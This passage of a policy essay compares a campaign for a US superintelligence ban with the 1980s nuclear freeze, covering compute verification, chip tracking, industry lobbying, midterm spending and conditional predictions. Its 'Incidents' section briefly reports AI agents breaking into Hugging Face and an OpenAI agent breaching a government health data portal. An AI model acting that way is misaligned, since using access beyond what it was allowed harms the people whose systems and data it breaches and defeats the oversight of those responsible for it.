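Inspectors would find 35,000 chips much more easily than 350, which fit into about 45 servers. Training for twice as long halves the number of chips needed, and better methods reduce it further. A lower limit would make the inspectors' job more like checking warhead production, which was the hardest part of the freeze.

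Governments also have trouble keeping track of chips. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped to provide restricted chips to China. American officials suspect one of its former executives of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The allegations remain unproven, but where the chips went is still in dispute even though the United States already has legal control over their export. A treaty would need a much better system for tracking them.

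Small violations of a freeze would have mattered little, because each side already had enough warheads to destroy the other. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single violation of a superintelligence ban could kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk lower, or thinks a dangerous system would need an enormous training run, can accept less thorough inspections.

Within the United States, verification should be much easier than it was in the Soviet Union. Congress can subpoena a company's records, require audits and protect employees who report violations. The hardest part to verify would be compliance with the Ban Act's rules about what a system can do. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, thinks more capable models are harder to oversee (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*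 (2026)). An inspector can, however, apply a limit on computing without understanding the model.

### Private builders and the missing appropriation

Opponents of the MX missile could win by persuading one chamber of Congress to refuse its annual funding. AI companies spend their own money and their investors', so they can carry on if Congress does nothing. The campaign for a ban therefore has to win both chambers and the president, while its opponents can block it with any one of the three, or with 41 senators. This is the campaign's largest disadvantage compared with the MX's opponents, and public support cannot remove it.

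Congress can still regulate private companies directly, with fines, prison terms and orders to stop, a power it never had over Soviet missile factories. Members would need a regular occasion to use that power, and the nearest equivalent to a yearly appropriation is the permission a company needs to build or export something. Data centres require land, building permits and grid connections, and sales of the best chips to China require licences. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct regulators to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Another bill, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would give data centres tax benefits only if they met efficiency standards. Neither bill concerns superintelligence, but Congress could attach a safety condition to a permit or a tax break,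 as it attached a condition concerning the Soviet Union to anti-satellite tests.

Trump may have made such conditions more useful. He told reporters in November that he would penalise companies that tried to build data centres outside the United States, while urging American towns to accept data centres. If he carries this out, more of the world's AI hardware will be subject to later American law.

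### What the industry wants

No missile contractor is known to have asked Congress to slow the arms race. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. The Associated Press reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

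These statements make it hard to call the campaign's fears ignorant, as Reagan's officials could with the freeze. But the three men want to slow development rather than ban it, which implies they still expect superintelligence to be built, and all three later signed the voluntary accord. The leading companies might also gain from a common speed limit that kept rivals from overtaking them, though that does not show their fears are insincere. The Associated Press notes that it is unclear how much oversight they would accept. A company that asks for regulation also gives Congress a respectable position between doing nothing and passing a ban. Arms control specialists who endorsed the freeze solely to get talks started held a similar middle position in 1982.

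The industry also spent heavily on the midterm elections, and not all on one side.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Backers | Anthropic and Amodei, among others | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among others |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
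| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

NDTV Profit gives these totals. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act. Bores lost although Public First spent $15 million to support him.

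The general election was harder for the industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the industry's political committees changed tactics as voters in both parties turned against AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that both groups largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections. A committee linked to Leading the Future made an exception for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

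The 2026 midterms are the best evidence that one condition of the 1980s no longer holds. After Reagan's landslide in 1984, no senator had reason to fear the freeze's supporters. In 2026, candidates in Texas, Ohio and elsewhere won after campaigning against data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concludes that the issue helped Democrats in important races. But there was a national swing against Republicans, so Graham might have lost anyway. Voters complained mostly about electricity, noise and jobs, and a member of Congress can satisfy those complaints without acting on superintelligence.

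Public First complicates the ban campaign because it helped to elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of AI laws in California and Colorado, who favour regulation. If they write the bills that Democrats support in 2027, the ban will lose some of its natural allies to a measure that can pass.

### Incidents

Senator Hatfield had to rely on the example of a faulty computer chip that frightened bomber crews for a morning. The incidents of 2026 were more serious. Nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal (VOA). KJZZ reported that U.S. technology outages also led Trump to replace the White House cyber director.

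Real incidents can move governments to act when warnings cannot, as the Cuban missile crisis moved them to agree to the test ban. But that treaty dealt with only part of what the protesters wanted, and governments in 2026 have also responded narrowly, answering break-ins with promises to monitor for them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the American and Chinese governments to concentrate on accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts a hospital. A law based on such incidents would require reports, security tests and perhaps a way to switch a system off. It would prohibit superintelligence only if people came to see the incidents as early forms of a larger disaster.

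### A prohibition on something that does not exist

Governments have banned weapons before deploying them. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither had done. The treaty did not require either country to close a factory, give up a weapon or argue about parity. The ban that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for has the same advantage, since superintelligence has not been built and no jobs depend on it.

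The comparison with the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit fails in an important way. Neither superpower badly wanted those weapons, because missiles on the ground did the job better. Several companies do want superintelligence. They have told investors that they are pursuing it and describe their present products as steps towards it, so they will see a ban as a loss. Governments also knew what counted as a nuclear weapon in orbit, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence. Any ban that takes effect in time will therefore have to cover existing methods and systems, and it will then meet the kind of resistance that the armed forces put up to a complete halt in the 1980s.

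### How much time there is

The House passed the freeze resolution 37 months after Forsberg's Call was published. The same interval from the Statement on Superintelligence ends in late November 2028, a few weeks after the next presidential election. The campaign for a superintelligence ban is ahead of that schedule, since its bill reached Congress in half the time. But the freeze resolution was not binding, and the testing limit that Hatfield sponsored came twelve and a half years after the Call.

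Supporters of a ban think they have little time, because companies already use AI to do much of the work of developing AI. If they are right, a movement that educates the public first and turns to law later will finish too late. If AI develops more gradually, the campaign would have time to recover from a defeat, as the opponents of nuclear testing did. Nobody knows which is true, which makes it harder to decide whether to start with public education or with law.

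### What one case can support

The freeze shows that a majority of more than 70 per cent, a huge rally and a string of ballot victories are not enough to produce binding law. It also shows how a proposal can be weakened, for example when a president makes an offer that gives doubtful members of Congress something else to vote for. It cannot be used to estimate how likely the ban campaign is to succeed.

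The rule of succession, a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where s is the number of past successes and n the number of past attempts. It assumes no other knowledge. With no past attempts, the estimate is one half. With the freeze as the only case, s = 0 and n = 1, and the estimate falls to one third. If we add the test ban and ABM campaigns as successes, s = 2 and n = 3, and it rises to three fifths. The estimate depends on which campaigns we count, and on whether a treaty that met only part of the demand is a success.

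Comparing conditions is more useful than counting results. Every binding nuclear treaty of the period had a president's support, a pattern that holds across several agreements, including some that protesters had little to do with. The claim that an alternative offer weakens a demand in Congress deserves less confidence because it rests mainly on the freeze. The record of the 1980s has no counterpart to private companies, the lack of an appropriation, or a technology that may help to develop itself, so predictions that depend on them are guesses.

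### Predictions and their signs

The predictions below hold only if their conditions do.

| If | Then | Signs in favour | Signs against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump continues to oppose a halt | No federal ban becomes law before January 2029 | The bill stays in committee, or he vetoes it | He signs a ban, or Congress overrides him |
| Members can vote for audits and incident reports | Most choose these over a ban | A version of the FRONTIER Act or the accord reaches the floor and the Ban Act does not | Members add the Ban Act's pause to such a bill and keep it there |
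| Congress attaches AI limits to bills that must pass | The limits cover exports, reporting or security | Restrictions on chip sales become part of the defence law | The same kind of bill caps training by American companies |
| Washington and Beijing go on treating AI as a race | They share warnings but accept no limits | They publish a threshold for reporting incidents | They agree on a cap, or on inspecting each other's data centres |
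| An AI incident causes deaths or great economic damage | Congress passes a strong law about that kind of incident | Hearings focus on the failed safeguard | Republican leaders endorse a general halt |
| A supporter of a ban becomes president in 2029 | A pause by statute becomes possible, but a treaty remains hard | The candidate names a limit on computing during the campaign | The candidate promises only guardrails |

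The prediction about a federal ban before 2029 is the safest. It could fail if Trump changed his mind, and he has reversed himself on AI before, at least in tone. A ban he agreed with Xi would also have a better chance in the Senate than one from a Democratic president, because his record would protect him from looking weak, as Reagan's did with the INF Treaty. So the talks with China deserve attention even though they have produced little. The sign to look for is a number in any agreement, such as a limit on training or a count of chips.

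The prediction about audits will be tested first. If the companies have hired auditors by 31 December, members will be able to say in January that the accord is working. If several companies miss the date, Democrats will have a strong argument for making audits compulsory. If the Ban Act gains sponsors, especially Republicans, after the companies have kept their promises, that would contradict the pattern of 1982.

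If a House committee takes up the reintroduced Ban Act, votes on amendments will be more informative than the vote on final passage. The nuclear freeze's six-vote margin in March 1983 was a better measure of its strength than the 278 votes it received on 4 May. A vote to strike the Ban Act's pause on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would separate members who want to stop development from those who only want to be on record against superintelligence. A large majority for the bill without the pause would repeat the May 1983 result.
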